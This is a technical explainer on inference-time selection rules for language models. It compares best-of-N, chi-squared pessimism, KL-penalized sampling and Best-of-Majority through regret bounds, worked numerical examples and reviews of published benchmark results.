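The reward model's mean squared error is only 0.0001, and half of that comes from slightly underrating the good response. Best-of-N still picks the bad response whenever it appears among the samples. With 10,000 samples, that happens 39% of the time, so the regret is about 0.39. With 100 samples, the bad response appears only 0.5% of the time and the good one is almost always present, so the regret is below 0.01.

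A well-chosen N solves this problem. However, Huang and colleagues also show that for every N there is some problem in which the regret of best-of-N is at least of order ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. Much of the available reward can be in responses too rare to find when N is small, while a large N can turn up a rare response that the reward model overrates. A developer who knows only C and ε therefore can't choose an N that guarantees regret of a lower order. The hard problem may be different for each N, so the result doesn't show that every N fails on the same prompt.

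### When no response is too rare

A developer can tune best-of-N in the three-response problem because the good policy makes no response more than 16 times as likely as the base policy does. Let C∞ be this largest ratio. For a maximum reward of 1, Huang and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee in terms of C∞:

regret of at most about e^(−N/C∞) + √(Nε²)

The imitating rule can now reproduce every response the good policy gives, so it fails only if the sample is unlucky. The chance of this shrinks exponentially with N, much faster than C/N, so N needs to be only a few times larger than C∞. The regret is then of order √(C∞ε²). If C∞ is no larger than C, this matches the attainable regret up to a logarithmic factor.

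The logarithm matters at realistic sizes. With C∞ = 16 and ε = 0.01, the guarantee requires about 74 samples and gives a regret bound of about 0.09. Without the logarithm, the bound would be 0.04. Including the logarithm in the general guarantee for tuned best-of-N raises that bound from 0.12 to about 0.19.

Tasks where each response is either correct or incorrect fall under this exception. Suppose a share s of the base policy's responses is correct. A policy that gives only those responses, in their original proportions, is a suitable comparison because no policy can have a higher true reward. It makes every correct response 1/s times as likely as under the base policy. Since this ratio is the same for all its responses, C and C∞ both equal 1/s. If the base policy is right one time in 16, both coefficients are 16. Di and colleagues obtain the same equality for a problem with a single correct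 answer.

Graded rewards can make the two coefficients very different. In another of Huang and colleagues' constructions, each response in a numbered list is a quarter as likely as the one before it under the base policy and half as likely under the good policy. The ratio of the good policy's probability to the base policy's therefore doubles with each step. If the ratio stops growing after 20 steps, C∞ is more than a million, but C is only about 7.7 because the good policy rarely gives the responses with the highest ratios. With ε = 0.01, tuning N to C∞ would make the error term about 10, which is ten times the maximum reward. The general guarantee still gives a regret of about 0.09, while the attainable regret is about 0.03.

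In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) doubt that the ratio has a useful upper limit for long responses with graded rewards. Small differences multiply over the length of a response. If a good policy made each of 500 words 5% more likely, it would make the whole response about 39 billion times as likely. If many of its responses were like that, C would also be enormous, and neither guarantee would be useful. Sriraman and Block also question measuring success by average reward, and find that tuned best-of-N is close to optimal when the measure is win rate.

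### Worst cases and ordinary prompts

These figures describe worst cases and don't predict results on a typical prompt. An ε of 0.01 also requires a very accurate reward model. With C = 16 and ε = 0.25, √(Cε²) is 1, so even the best attainable guarantee allows selection to lose all the reward. Selection may still work well with such a reward model, but this theory can't guarantee it.

The bounds can be too pessimistic partly because mean squared error counts harmless mistakes, such as adding the same amount to every true reward. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoid this by subtracting the base policy's average from both the scores and the true rewards before measuring the error. They show that a small error by this measure is enough to limit regret.

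The direction of an error also matters, because underrating bad responses raises ε as much as overrating them but makes a bad choice less likely. Huang and colleagues plotted one reward model's scores for thousands of responses to a maths problem, and the highest-scoring correct response beat every incorrect one. For that prompt, best-of-N would always choose a correct response once N was large enough. They acknowledge that their assumptions may be too pessimistic in such cases.

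*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a regret bound that depends on the largest error in any single score. If every score is within 0.05 of the true reward, best-of-N loses at most 0.1 compared with the best response it sampled, no matter how many it samples. But to rely on this bound, a developer would have to know that no possible response has a large error. In the three-response problem, the largest error is 1, and a developer who tested the reward model on 1,000 ordinary responses would have a 5% chance of seeing it.

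C and ε also vary from prompt to prompt, and a developer normally knows neither. Suppose ε is 0.01 on two maths problems, and the base policy solves one half the time and the other once in 1,000 attempts. Under the guarantee for correct-or-incorrect tasks, the easy problem needs about 9 samples, giving an error term of 0.03, and the hard problem needs about 4,600. Using 4,600 samples for both would raise the easy problem's error term to 0.68, while using 9 for both would almost always miss the correct answer to the hard problem.

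## How does chi-squared pessimism choose a response?

Best-of-N has only one setting, N, so widening the search also weakens protection against errors. Huang and colleagues propose a rule, InferenceTimePessimism, that controls the two separately. N sets how many responses the rule samples, and a second setting, β, limits how far its choices can move from the base policy. The rule then picks one of the sampled responses at random, giving higher-scoring responses better odds.

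### What the rule maximizes

Let p(y) again be the probability of response y under the base policy, and let q(y) be the probability that the selection rule returns it. The ideal q is the one with the highest value of

average score under q − β × chi-squared divergence of q from p

The chi-squared divergence is half the average, over the base policy's responses, of (q(y)/p(y) − 1)². It is zero when q and p are the same, and the square penalizes large ratios heavily. Always returning one response carries a penalty of 0.5β if the base policy gives that response half the time, but 49.5β if the base policy gives it 1% of the time. A very large β therefore keeps the choice close to the base policy, while a β close to zero leads the method to choose the highest-scoring response.

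The reason for choosing this penalty is the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, which limits the reward model's average error under q to √(Cε²), where C is now q's coverage coefficient. For any positive β, √(Cε²) is at most βC/2 + ε²/(2β), so

average true reward ≥ average score − βC/2 − ε²/(2β)

The chi-squared divergence equals (C − 1)/2, so βC/2 is the rule's penalty plus a constant, and the last term does not depend on q. Maximizing the objective therefore maximizes a guaranteed minimum for the average true reward, which makes the rule pessimistic.

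The idea comes from *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), which added a chi-squared penalty to Direct Preference Optimization, a method that trains a language model directly on human comparisons. InferenceTimePessimism applies a similar penalty when choosing a response, without changing the model.

### Solving for the probabilities

Raising q(y) slightly increases the average score in proportion to y's score and increases the penalty in proportion to β × q(y)/p(y). If two responses offered different net gains, moving a little probability from the worse one to the better one would improve the objective. At the best q, every response that the rule ever returns must therefore offer the same net gain, λ:

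score(y) − β × q(y)/p(y) = λ

Solving this for q(y) would give a negative probability to any response that scores below λ. The rule never returns those responses, so the full solution is

q(y) = p(y) × max(0, (score(y) − λ)/β)

The second factor is the response's weight, which is its probability under the rule divided by its probability under the base policy. The weight is zero when the score is below λ and rises linearly with the score above λ. Raising λ lowers the weights, so exactly one value of λ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

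### Five equally likely responses

Suppose the base policy gives five responses equally often, and they score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. To find λ, first assume that all five score above it, then drop the lowest-scoring response until the assumption holds for those that remain. At each stage,

λ = average score of the remaining responses − β / share of responses remaining

With β = 0.1, the first attempt gives λ = 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Two responses score less than that, so the assumption was wrong. Dropping the response that scores 0.2 gives 0.7 − 0.1/0.8 = 0.575, and dropping the next gives 0.8 − 0.1/0.6 = 0.633. Dropping the response that scores 0.6 gives 0.9 − 0.1/0.4 = 0.65, and the remaining two responses score more than this. Their weights are (1.0 − 0.65)/0.1 = 3.5 and (0.8 − 0.65)/0.1 = 1.5. Multiplying these by the base probability of 0.2 gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

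With β = 0.4, the first attempt gives λ = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The lowest-scoring response is exactly at the threshold, so it gets a weight of zero.

| Score | Probability with β = 0.1 | Probability with β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average score | 0.94 | 0.80 |

The base policy's average is 0.6. When β is 0.04 or less, the rule always returns the top response. When β is 2, the probabilities range only from 0.16 to 0.24.

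Adding the same amount to every score raises λ by that amount and changes none of the probabilities, so the prompt-level shifts that disrupt ensembles are harmless here. The scale of the scores matters, as it does for the variance rule, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

### From samples to a choice

A developer can't list everything the base policy might write, so the N samples stand in for the full distribution, each with a probability of 1/N. The algorithm has four steps:

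1. Sample N responses from the base policy and score them.
2. Sort the scores and find λ by the dropping procedure above.
3. Go through the responses one at a time. Accept each with probability (score − λ) / (maximum possible score − λ), or zero if it scores below λ.
4. Return the first response accepted.

Steps 3 and 4 are rejection sampling, a standard way to draw from one distribution using samples from another. In the example with β = 0.1 and a maximum score of 1, the algorithm always accepts a response that scores 1.0, accepts one that scores 0.8 with probability 0.15/0.35, or 43%, and never accepts the others. It goes through an average of 3.5 responses to accept one, and the accepted responses have the intended 70:30 split.

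Huang and colleagues' theoretical version uses a fresh set of responses for step 3, but their experiments reuse the first set. If no response is accepted, the theoretical version returns one more response from the base policy, and the experimental version returns the best-of-N choice. Accepting none is rare if N is large enough for the chosen β. With scores between 0 and 1, β = 0.1 and 100 samples, the chance is below 1 in 10,000.

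The algorithm doesn't need the base policy's probability for each response. More likely kinds of response already appear more often among the samples, so the weights can depend on the scores alone. Compared with best-of-N, the algorithm only adds sorting the scores and a little arithmetic, which take almost no time compared with generating the responses.

The method has to choose at random. Weights rise with scores, so always returning the response with the highest weight would be the same as best-of-N.

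### A rare error

Suppose the base policy gives a bad response once in 1,000 attempts, and the reward model mistakenly gives it the maximum score of 1. Every other response scores 0.5. With N = 5,000, best-of-N returns the bad response 99.3% of the time.

The average score is 0.5005, so λ is 0.4005 for chi-squared pessimism with β = 0.1. The bad response has a weight of (1 − 0.4005)/0.1, or about 6, so the rule returns it about six times as often as the base policy does, or about 0.6% of the time.

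The weight is small because λ can never be lower than the average score minus β. This puts a ceiling on every weight:

weight ≤ 1 + (score − average score)/β

With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, chi-squared pessimism can make a response at most 11 times as likely as it was under the base policy. For best-of-N, the limit is N, which is 5,000 here. Best-of-N could also keep the bad response down to 0.6%, but it would have to sample only six responses.

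Under chi-squared pessimism, the figure stays at about 0.6% whether the developer samples 100 responses or 5,000. The bad response is usually absent from a set of 100. It appears about five times in a typical set of 5,000, but thousands of other responses in that set also have positive weights and could be chosen instead. More samples make λ more accurate and bring the selection closer to the intended distribution, but they do not loosen the limit.

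Lowering β raises the bad response's share to 5% at β = 0.01 and 50% at β = 0.001, so a developer who sets β too low can still get overoptimization.

### Rarity in place of uncertainty

Chi-squared pessimism limits the bad response because it is rare. The rule doesn't estimate whether the response's score is reliable, so Yu and colleagues' objection about unusually good responses applies. If the response that appears once in 1,000 attempts really were worth 1, the rule would still return it only 0.6% of the time, while best-of-N with 5,000 samples would almost always find it.

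The table shows how the outcome depends on how often the base policy produces the top-scoring kind of response. All other responses still score 0.5, and β is 0.1.

| Share of the base policy's responses that score 1 | Share of the rule's choices |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 6% |
| 10% | 55% |
| 20% or more | 100% |

Whether this caution helps depends on how often rare high scores are right, which the rule cannot determine. If the top-scoring response is worth either 1 or 0 and the others are worth 0.5, choosing it is better on average only if it is worth 1 more than half the time.

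Rarity here refers to a response's score, not its wording. Almost any long response is unique, but the rule does not penalize it for that. If a fifth of the base policy's responses score 1, the rule in this example will always choose one of them, even if each uses completely different words.

The same is true of common errors. Suppose a fifth of the responses flatter the user, and the reward model scores all of them at 1 when they deserve 0.5. With β = 0.1, the rule will return flattery every time. This is consistent with the error bound, because ε is about 0.22 when a fifth of the responses are overestimated by this much, but only about 0.016 when one in 1,000 is. A developer who expected errors this common would need a much larger β, which would also reduce the benefit of accurate scores.

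### How a KL penalty differs

Most methods that train language models on human feedback penalize a different measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average of ln(q(y)/p(y)) over the responses that q produces. Repeating the argument about net gains with this penalty gives

q(y) proportional to p(y) × e^(score(y)/β)

With the KL penalty, the weights grow exponentially with the score, because a logarithm rises very slowly. When a response is already 1,000 times as likely as under the base policy, making it slightly likelier increases the chi-squared penalty by 1,000β per unit of probability. The KL penalty increases by only about 7β per unit, apart from a constant that is the same for every response.

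In the example of the rare error, the KL penalty with β = 0.1 returns the bad response 13% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the chi-squared penalty. At β = 0.05, the figures are 96% and 1.1%. But β multiplies a different quantity in each rule, so it would be fairer to compare the rules with each at its own best β.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues give an example that answers it. The training comparisons happen to include neither of two rare responses, and the reward model gets them the wrong way round. One version looks like this:

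| Response | Probability under the base policy | True reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Poor | 49.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Rare and good | 0.05% | 1 | 0 |
| Rare and bad | 0.05% | 0 | 1 |

No rule could learn from these scores that the rare good response is worth choosing. A sensible aim is to return the adequate response every time, for a true reward of 0.5. Their paper mixes the chi-squared penalty with a KL one for technical reasons, but the contrast is easy to see with each penalty on its own. These are the average true rewards:

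| β | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.365 | 0.375 |
| 0.25 | 0.438 | 0.499 |
| 0.145 | 0.470 | 0.499 |
| 0.1 | 0.433 | 0.498 |
| 0.05 | 0.022 | 0.497 |

The KL rule returns too many poor responses when β is large, and it returns the rare bad response almost every time when β is small. Its best result, at a β of about 0.145, is only 0.03 below the target, so a KL penalty can work reasonably well here if the developer tunes β carefully. The chi-squared rule gets closer to the target and is much less sensitive to β. Its weights can reach zero, so it can exclude the poor responses completely while keeping the probability of the rare bad one well under 1%. Huang, Zhan and colleagues also construct a harder problem in which training with a KL penalty loses substantial reward at every value of β.

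### Why the KL version can need so many samples

Exponential weights are also harder to reproduce from samples. On average, rejection sampling has to go through as many responses as the largest weight before it accepts one, counting weights after the probabilities have been made to add up to 1. With scores between 0 and 1, the largest possible weight is 1 + 1/β for the chi-squared penalty and about e^(1/β) for the KL penalty:

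| β | Chi-squared penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 148 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 22,026 |
| 0.05 | 21 | 485 million |

A better sampling method would not remove the difficulty. Suppose one response in 100,000 scores 1 and all the others score 0. With β = 0.1, the KL solution returns the response that scores 1 18% of the time. A set of 10,000 samples contains that response less than 10% of the time, so no method that chooses from those samples can match that rate.

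*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies a simpler way to approximate the KL solution. It samples n responses and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(score/β). For scores between 0 and 1, the paper proves that the KL divergence between the intended distribution and the actual one is at most

sinh²(1/(2β)) / n

Here sinh is the hyperbolic sine, and for small β the numerator is roughly e^(1/β)/4. Reducing this bound to 0.1 takes about 370 samples at β = 0.2, 55,000 at β = 0.1 and 1.2 billion at β = 0.05. These are worst cases, and far fewer samples may be enough when high-scoring responses are common. But a developer with 512 samples can rely on the bound for that accuracy only if β is at least 0.19.

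### Between the two penalties

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, argue that neither kind of weight suits every prompt. In their analysis, straight-line weights add too little probability to the few responses that stand out when high scores are rare, and exponential weights distort the distribution too much when many responses score near the maximum. They propose a family of penalties with a setting α that runs from 1, which gives exponential weights, to 2, which gives straight-line ones. At α = 1.5, the weights grow as the square of a straight-line function of the score. Their method chooses α separately for each prompt, based on how the highest scores in the sample are spread.

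Some of the caution the paper describes comes from its formula for the straight-line case, which has no threshold to solve for. At α = 2, the formula makes each weight proportional to 1 + score/β. In the five-response example, it would return the top response at most a third of the time, however small β was. The exact chi-squared solution returns that response 70% of the time at β = 0.1 and every time at β = 0.04, so a developer can make the rule much less cautious than the paper's analysis implies.

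Their advice to select most aggressively when few responses score near the top also depends on trusting rare high scores. But the rare error in the earlier example also leaves few responses near the top.

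## What is guaranteed when more responses are sampled?

The guarantee for best-of-N weakens once N is too large, because its error term, √(Nε²), keeps growing. Chi-squared pessimism has a guarantee with no such term. For a maximum reward of 1, Huang and colleagues prove that once N is large enough for the chosen β, the rule has

regret of at most about √(Cε²) + βC + ε²/β

As before, C is the good policy's coverage coefficient and ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the base policy's responses. N doesn't appear in the formula and only has to be at least of order 1/β, ignoring a logarithmic factor.

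Each term has its own cause. √(Cε²) comes from errors in the scores of the good policy's responses. If those scores are too low, the rule may not select these responses, and changing β can't prevent that. βC comes from the penalty, which can keep the rule closer to the base policy than the good policy is, even when the scores are right. ε²/β comes from relying on wrong scores. A smaller β lets the rule favour rare responses more strongly, including overrated ones.

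The best compromise is β = ε/√C, which makes βC and ε²/β both equal to √(Cε²). The total is then of the same order as the loss no rule can avoid. With C = 16 and ε = 0.01, the best β is 0.0025:

| β | √(Cε²) | βC | ε²/β | Total | Samples needed (1/β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.004 | 0.44 | 40 |
| 0.0025 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 400 |
| 0.00025 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.4 | 0.44 | 4,000 |

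Setting β ten times too small weakens the guarantee as much as setting it ten times too large. When β is below 0.0001, ε²/β is more than 1, so the guarantee no longer rules out losing all the reward.

These figures leave out constants and logarithms. Including them barely changes the bound at the best β, to 0.13, but the proof then requires about 280,000 samples. The theorem therefore shows how the required N grows as β shrinks, but it is little help in choosing a value of N.

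### How the proof works

The proof starts with an ideal version of the rule that knows the base policy's whole distribution. Let C′ be this rule's own coverage coefficient. The rule maximizes average score minus the chi-squared penalty, so the good policy can't do better on that measure. This means that

good policy's average score − rule's average score ≤ βC/2 − βC′/2

The earlier Cauchy–Schwarz bounds then connect scores to true rewards. They add at most √(Cε²) to the regret for the good policy's scores and at most βC′/2 + ε²/(2β) for the rule's. Adding these up cancels βC′/2 and leaves

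regret ≤ √(Cε²) + βC/2 + ε²/(2β)

The cancellation limits how much harm errors in the scores can do. Moving further from the base policy allows larger errors but also raises the penalty, so the rule moves further only if higher scores offset the added penalty.

In practice, the rule has to estimate λ, the score below which it never returns a response, from N samples. The estimated λ makes the weights average exactly 1 over those samples, but their average over all the base policy's possible responses may not be 1. A single weight can be as large as about 1/β, so a few rare responses may account for much of this true average, and estimating it takes somewhat more than 1/β samples. With that many samples, the true average is very likely to be between 1/2 and 3/2, and a deviation of that size changes only the constants in the guarantee.

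The final step accounts for the chance that rejection sampling accepts no response. This chance falls exponentially as N grows. With β = 0.0025, it is below 1% after about 1,800 responses, even in the worst case. The theoretical version samples a fresh set of responses for rejection sampling, so the base policy generates about 2N responses in total.

### What "scaling-monotonic" means

Huang and colleagues call their rule scaling-monotonic because, for any fixed β, the same upper bound on regret holds for every sufficiently large N. In the earlier problem with three responses, where a rare bad response has the highest score, the regret of best-of-N rises from 0.39 with 10,000 samples to 0.99 with 100,000. Chi-squared pessimism with β = 0.0025 returns the bad response about 0.14% of the time, no matter how large N is.

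The guarantee only sets a floor on quality, although its name suggests that quality never falls as N grows. Huang and colleagues note that a rule that starts above the floor can decline towards it. Suppose a developer sets β to 0.00001 in the same problem and uses the best-of-N choice whenever rejection sampling accepts nothing. With 100 samples, the bad response rarely appears and the regret is below 0.01. With a very large number of samples, the regret settles at about 0.15, whereas under best-of-N it would approach 1. The theorem gives no useful bound at this β, however, because ε²/β is 10.

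The guarantee also covers only the average result for a prompt. A rule with an average regret of 0.12 might return a perfect response 88% of the time and a worthless one the other 12%.

A more serious difficulty is that the best β depends on C and ε, which are unknown and vary between prompts. If a developer chose β = 0.0025 because they thought ε was 0.01, but it was really 0.03, ε²/β would be 0.36, whereas the best β would have kept it to 0.12. Huang and colleagues still consider the method an improvement on best-of-N, which can't reach the optimal guarantee in general even when C and ε are known. They suggest tuning only β and making N as large as the budget allows. Sriraman and Block prove that a coverage-regularized version of best-of-N has a guarantee on win rate that also doesn't weaken as N grows.

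### The fewest samples that could be enough

At the best β, chi-squared pessimism needs about √C/ε samples, or 400 in the example, which is about three times the 137 used by tuned best-of-N. Huang and colleagues prove that for any N up to about 1/ε, there is a problem with good coverage in which every rule limited to N samples has regret of at least order 1/N, ignoring logarithms. Any rule that guarantees the optimal regret therefore needs at least about 1/ε samples, or 100 in the example.

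As with best-of-N, the difficulty is that a good policy may get part of its reward from responses too rare to appear among N samples. The proven minimum number of samples and the number chi-squared pessimism requires both grow with 1/ε, but only the second includes a factor of √C. Another rule might therefore need fewer samples when coverage is poor.

### Trusting scores only for common answers

Di and colleagues obtain a similar guarantee from a simpler rule, Best-of-Majority. It is meant for tasks such as maths problems, where many responses end in the same answer and a developer can count how often each one appears. The rule has three steps:

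1. Sample N responses and calculate the share that gives each answer.
2. Discard every answer whose share is below a threshold, α.
3. Submit the k remaining answers with the highest scores, or all of them if there are fewer than k.

The rule selects a single answer when k = 1, and only the best submitted answer counts when k is larger. The threshold is a form of pessimism because the scores of rare answers are the most likely to be wrong.

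The guarantee assumes that one answer is better than all the others and has a true reward of 1. C is then 1 divided by that answer's share of the base policy's responses. With α = 3/(4C),

regret ≤ ε* + √(4Cε²/k) + 5C × e^(−N/(32C))

Here ε* is the error in the best answer's score. The middle term uses the fact that a common answer's score can't be far off if the mean squared error is small. An answer with share p whose score is off by e adds p × e² to the mean squared error, so e can be at most ε/√p. With enough samples, every answer that passes the threshold almost certainly has a share of at least 1/(4C), which limits its error to √(4Cε²).

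With C = 16 and ε = 0.01, the threshold is 4.7% and the error is at most 0.08. If the rule submits four answers, the same limit applies to the sum of their squared errors, so at least one answer has an error of at most 0.04. The exponential term covers the chance that an unlucky sample leads the rule to discard the best answer or keep a rare one. It falls below 0.01 at about 4,600 samples. No term in the bound grows with N, and no rule can improve on the bound by more than a constant factor.

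In the problem with three responses, the threshold removes the bad response and keeps the good one, which has a share of 6.25%. With 1,000 samples, the good response has about a 1.5% chance of falling below the threshold. Far fewer than 4,600 samples can therefore be enough.

### A stricter definition

Di and colleagues also formally define scaling-monotonic. A rule is scaling-monotonic if, with the prompt, C and k fixed, for every target δ above zero there are values ε₀ and N₀ such that its regret is below δ whenever ε is at most ε₀ and N is at least N₀.

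Best-of-N fails the requirement that a single ε₀ work for every N above N₀. For k = 1, ε = 0.01 and N = 10,000, the proof uses two rare answers that together make up 0.04% of the base policy's responses. Both score slightly higher than the best answer but are worth 0.25 less. At least one of them appears among the samples 98% of the time, so best-of-N loses about 0.25. If the developer may submit four answers, the proof uses eight such rare answers, enough to fill all four places. For any ε above zero, a large enough N allows a substantial loss.

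Majority voting, which returns the most common answer, can fail even with a perfect reward model. So can weighted voting, which multiplies each answer's share by its score. This example follows the construction in the proof, with C = 16:

| Answer | Share of responses | True reward and score | Share × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 6.25% | 1 | 0.0625 |
| Mediocre | 25% | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Worthless | 68.75% | 0 | 0 |

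Majority voting returns the worthless answer and weighted voting returns the mediocre one. Extra samples only make these choices more certain. Best-of-N would return the best answer as soon as it was sampled.

Something similar happens on real problems, where voting can help or hurt depending on whether the most common answer is right. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compared a vote among 64 samples with a single sample on 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for a small Qwen model and on 65.7% for a small Llama model. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting helped a great deal on a few questions.

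Chi-squared pessimism with a fixed β is scaling-monotonic under Huang and colleagues' definition but not under Di and colleagues' stricter one, which requires regret to approach zero as the reward model becomes accurate. A fixed β can prevent that. In the earlier example with five equally likely responses, the rule with β = 0.1 returned the top response 70% of the time. Even if every score were correct, its regret would stay at 0.06 for any number of samples. A developer could meet any particular regret target by lowering β, but no single β meets every target.

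Best-of-Majority satisfies the stricter definition with a single threshold, but only because the definition assumes C is known. If a developer sets α above the best answer's share, more samples make the rule more likely to discard that answer. Di and colleagues describe the property as guaranteeing that performance won't degrade as N grows, but their definition allows declines that keep regret below δ.

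### Best-of-Majority on maths problems

Di and colleagues tested the rule with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, and a reward model trained for maths. They used three benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH-500 (which is harder) and AIME24 (30 competition problems). The table shows the percentage of problems solved when each rule could submit one answer or ten.

| Rule | GSM8K, 1 | GSM8K, 10 | MATH-500, 1 | MATH-500, 10 | AIME24, 1 | AIME24, 10 |
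|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 82.7 | 93.0 | 86.4 | 90.0 | 36.7 | 60.0 |
| Best-of-N | 83.6 | 93.3 | 83.6 | 90.0 | 53.3 | 73.3 |
| Best-of-Majority, α = 0.005 | 85.3 | 92.4 | 86.8 | 90.2 | 53.3 | 70.0 |
| Best-of-Majority, α = 0.015 | 86.2 | 91.2 | 87.4 | 89.8 | 50.0 | 60.0 |

When each method gave one answer, Best-of-Majority beat majority voting and best-of-N on GSM8K and MATH-500. On MATH-500, however, majority voting achieved most of that improvement over best-of-N without a reward model. On AIME24, Best-of-Majority matched best-of-N at the lower threshold and solved one fewer problem at the higher one, a difference of 3.3 points.

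In the results for ten answers on AIME24, best-of-N solved 22 problems and Best-of-Majority with α = 0.015 solved 18. The threshold had removed correct answers that the base policy gave less than 1.5% of the time. This happened on hard problems, where a developer would have the most reason to sample many responses.

The researchers also varied N from 100 to 2,000 on AIME24. Best-of-N tended to get worse as N grew, while Best-of-Majority stayed fairly steady and did better than both alternatives with 200 or more samples. The overall conclusion was the same with a weaker reward model.

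The version of best-of-N in these tests may have been easier to beat than the usual one, because it gave each answer the average score of all the responses that ended in it. Averaging evens out lucky high scores for common answers, but an answer that appears only once keeps its score. Ordinary best-of-N uses the highest score of any response, which gives a common answer many chances to score well. Some of the threshold's benefit could therefore come from correcting a problem that the averaging created.

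### Responses that never repeat

Counting works for maths because a program can extract the final answer from each response and treat 0.5 and 1/2 as the same. *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (2025) notes that majority voting is hard to apply to open-ended text, where answers are hard to extract and compare this way. Two essays or summaries almost never match word for word. If all 500 responses are different, each has a share of 0.2%. A threshold above 0.2% discards every response, and a lower one keeps them all, which turns Best-of-Majority back into best-of-N. The assumption of a single best answer also makes little sense for an essay.

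One alternative is to count responses with similar meanings as repeats. In *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026) converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its content, grouped similar lists and chose a typical member of the largest group. With 256 samples from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, choosing this way rather than at random raised accuracy from 66.0% to 70.1% on a coding benchmark and from 52.8% to 63.9% on MATH-500. On MATH-500, grouping whole responses did worse than grouping only their final answers, because differences in wording and reasoning affected the groups.

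Choosing the response closest to the average of the whole sample worked almost as well on MATH-500, so the groups added little. Ontalvilla and colleagues caution that responses with similar numbers don't always mean the same thing. A correct proof and a copy with one wrong step could easily end up in the same group, and the group's size then wouldn't help choose between them. Chi-squared pessimism doesn't need groups because it uses only the responses' scores.

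## Does chi-squared pessimism beat best-of-N in tests?

Chi-squared pessimism does much better than best-of-N when the reward model is weak and N stays fixed at several thousand. The two rules perform about equally with better reward models, and the published tests don't show a clear advantage for chi-squared pessimism over best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

Huang and colleagues ran the main experiments on problems with checkable answers: GSM8K, 512 harder problems from the MATH benchmark, and about 200 college maths and chemistry questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. The five base policies were Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3-3B, Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters), Phi-3-Small (7 billion) and Mistral-7B. The four reward models were OASST (1.4 billion), Gemma-RM (2 billion), Llama-RM (3 billion) and ARMO-RM (8 billion). The researchers generated about 20,000 responses to each prompt,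 drew 50 random sets of N responses, and averaged each rule's accuracy over the sets.

In the main comparison, both rules chose from 8,192 responses. The table shows how much each rule changed accuracy on GSM8K compared with taking a single response from the base policy. The changes are relative, so a 10% gain would raise an accuracy of 50% to 55%.

| Base policy | OASST, best-of-N | OASST, pessimism | ARMO-RM, best-of-N | ARMO-RM, pessimism |
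|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.61% | 0.87% | 13.12% | 12.44% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.06% | 0.25% | 5.87% | 4.79% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.35% | 5.20% | 30.49% | 29.66% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.10% | 4.15% | 63.69% | 53.19% |

With OASST, the weakest reward model, best-of-N did worse than not selecting at all. Pessimism avoided this loss but did only slightly better than not selecting, and for the two Phi models its gain was smaller than the margin of error. With ARMO-RM, best-of-N had a higher average than pessimism for every base policy, but only the difference for Mistral-7B was larger than the margins of error.

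The paper's tables contain 44 such comparisons across all the tasks, and the two rules' margins of error overlap in 38 of them, including 11 of the 12 for Phi-3-Mini. Of the six where the margins don't overlap, pessimism won five, all with OASST, and best-of-N won one, with ARMO-RM. Across all 44, pessimism had the higher average in 20 of the 22 comparisons with the two smaller reward models, while best-of-N had the higher average in 14 of the 22 with the two larger ones.

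One rule could still be better than the other even though their error margins overlap. Both were tested on the same problems, so an unusually hard set would have lowered both results. Measuring the difference problem by problem would have removed much of that noise, particularly on MMLU, where the margins were often 5 percentage points or more.

Huang and colleagues suspect that the results are close because every answer was graded only as right or wrong. The coverage coefficients C and C∞ are then equal, and best-of-N has a nearly optimal guarantee. They expect a larger difference when the grading is finer, for example when it covers the steps of a proof as well as the final answer.

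But that guarantee is for a well-chosen N and is very weak at N = 8,192, where the error term √(Nε²) would be about 0.9 even if ε were only 0.01. A likelier explanation is that the larger reward models made few serious mistakes among their highest scores, so a large N did little harm. That would also explain why pessimism clearly won only with the weakest reward model.

### Tuning one rule and not the other

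The comparison gave pessimism an advantage, because Huang and colleagues reported its results at the best β they found but kept best-of-N at N = 8,192. They don't mention choosing β on separate problems, so some of pessimism's lead may come from picking the β that happened to suit the test problems.

The advantage is larger than it may seem, because with a small enough β, pessimism always returns the top-scoring response, as best-of-N does. A search that included such values could therefore do at least as well as best-of-N on any set of problems. Pessimism's large loss with Mistral-7B and ARMO-RM suggests that the smallest β in the search was still too large.

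A made-up example shows how much a fixed N can distort the comparison. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a response is correct only if its score is between 0.5 and 0.99. The 1% of responses with the highest scores are then all wrong.

| Rule | Chance of a correct response |
|---|---|
| One response from the base policy | 49% |
| Best of 8,192 | Almost 0% |
| Best of 6 | 93% |
| Chi-squared pessimism, β = 0.125 | 96% |

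When the baseline is best-of-8,192, pessimism appears to fix a severe problem completely, but it beats best-of-6 by only about 3 percentage points and needs many more samples to do so.

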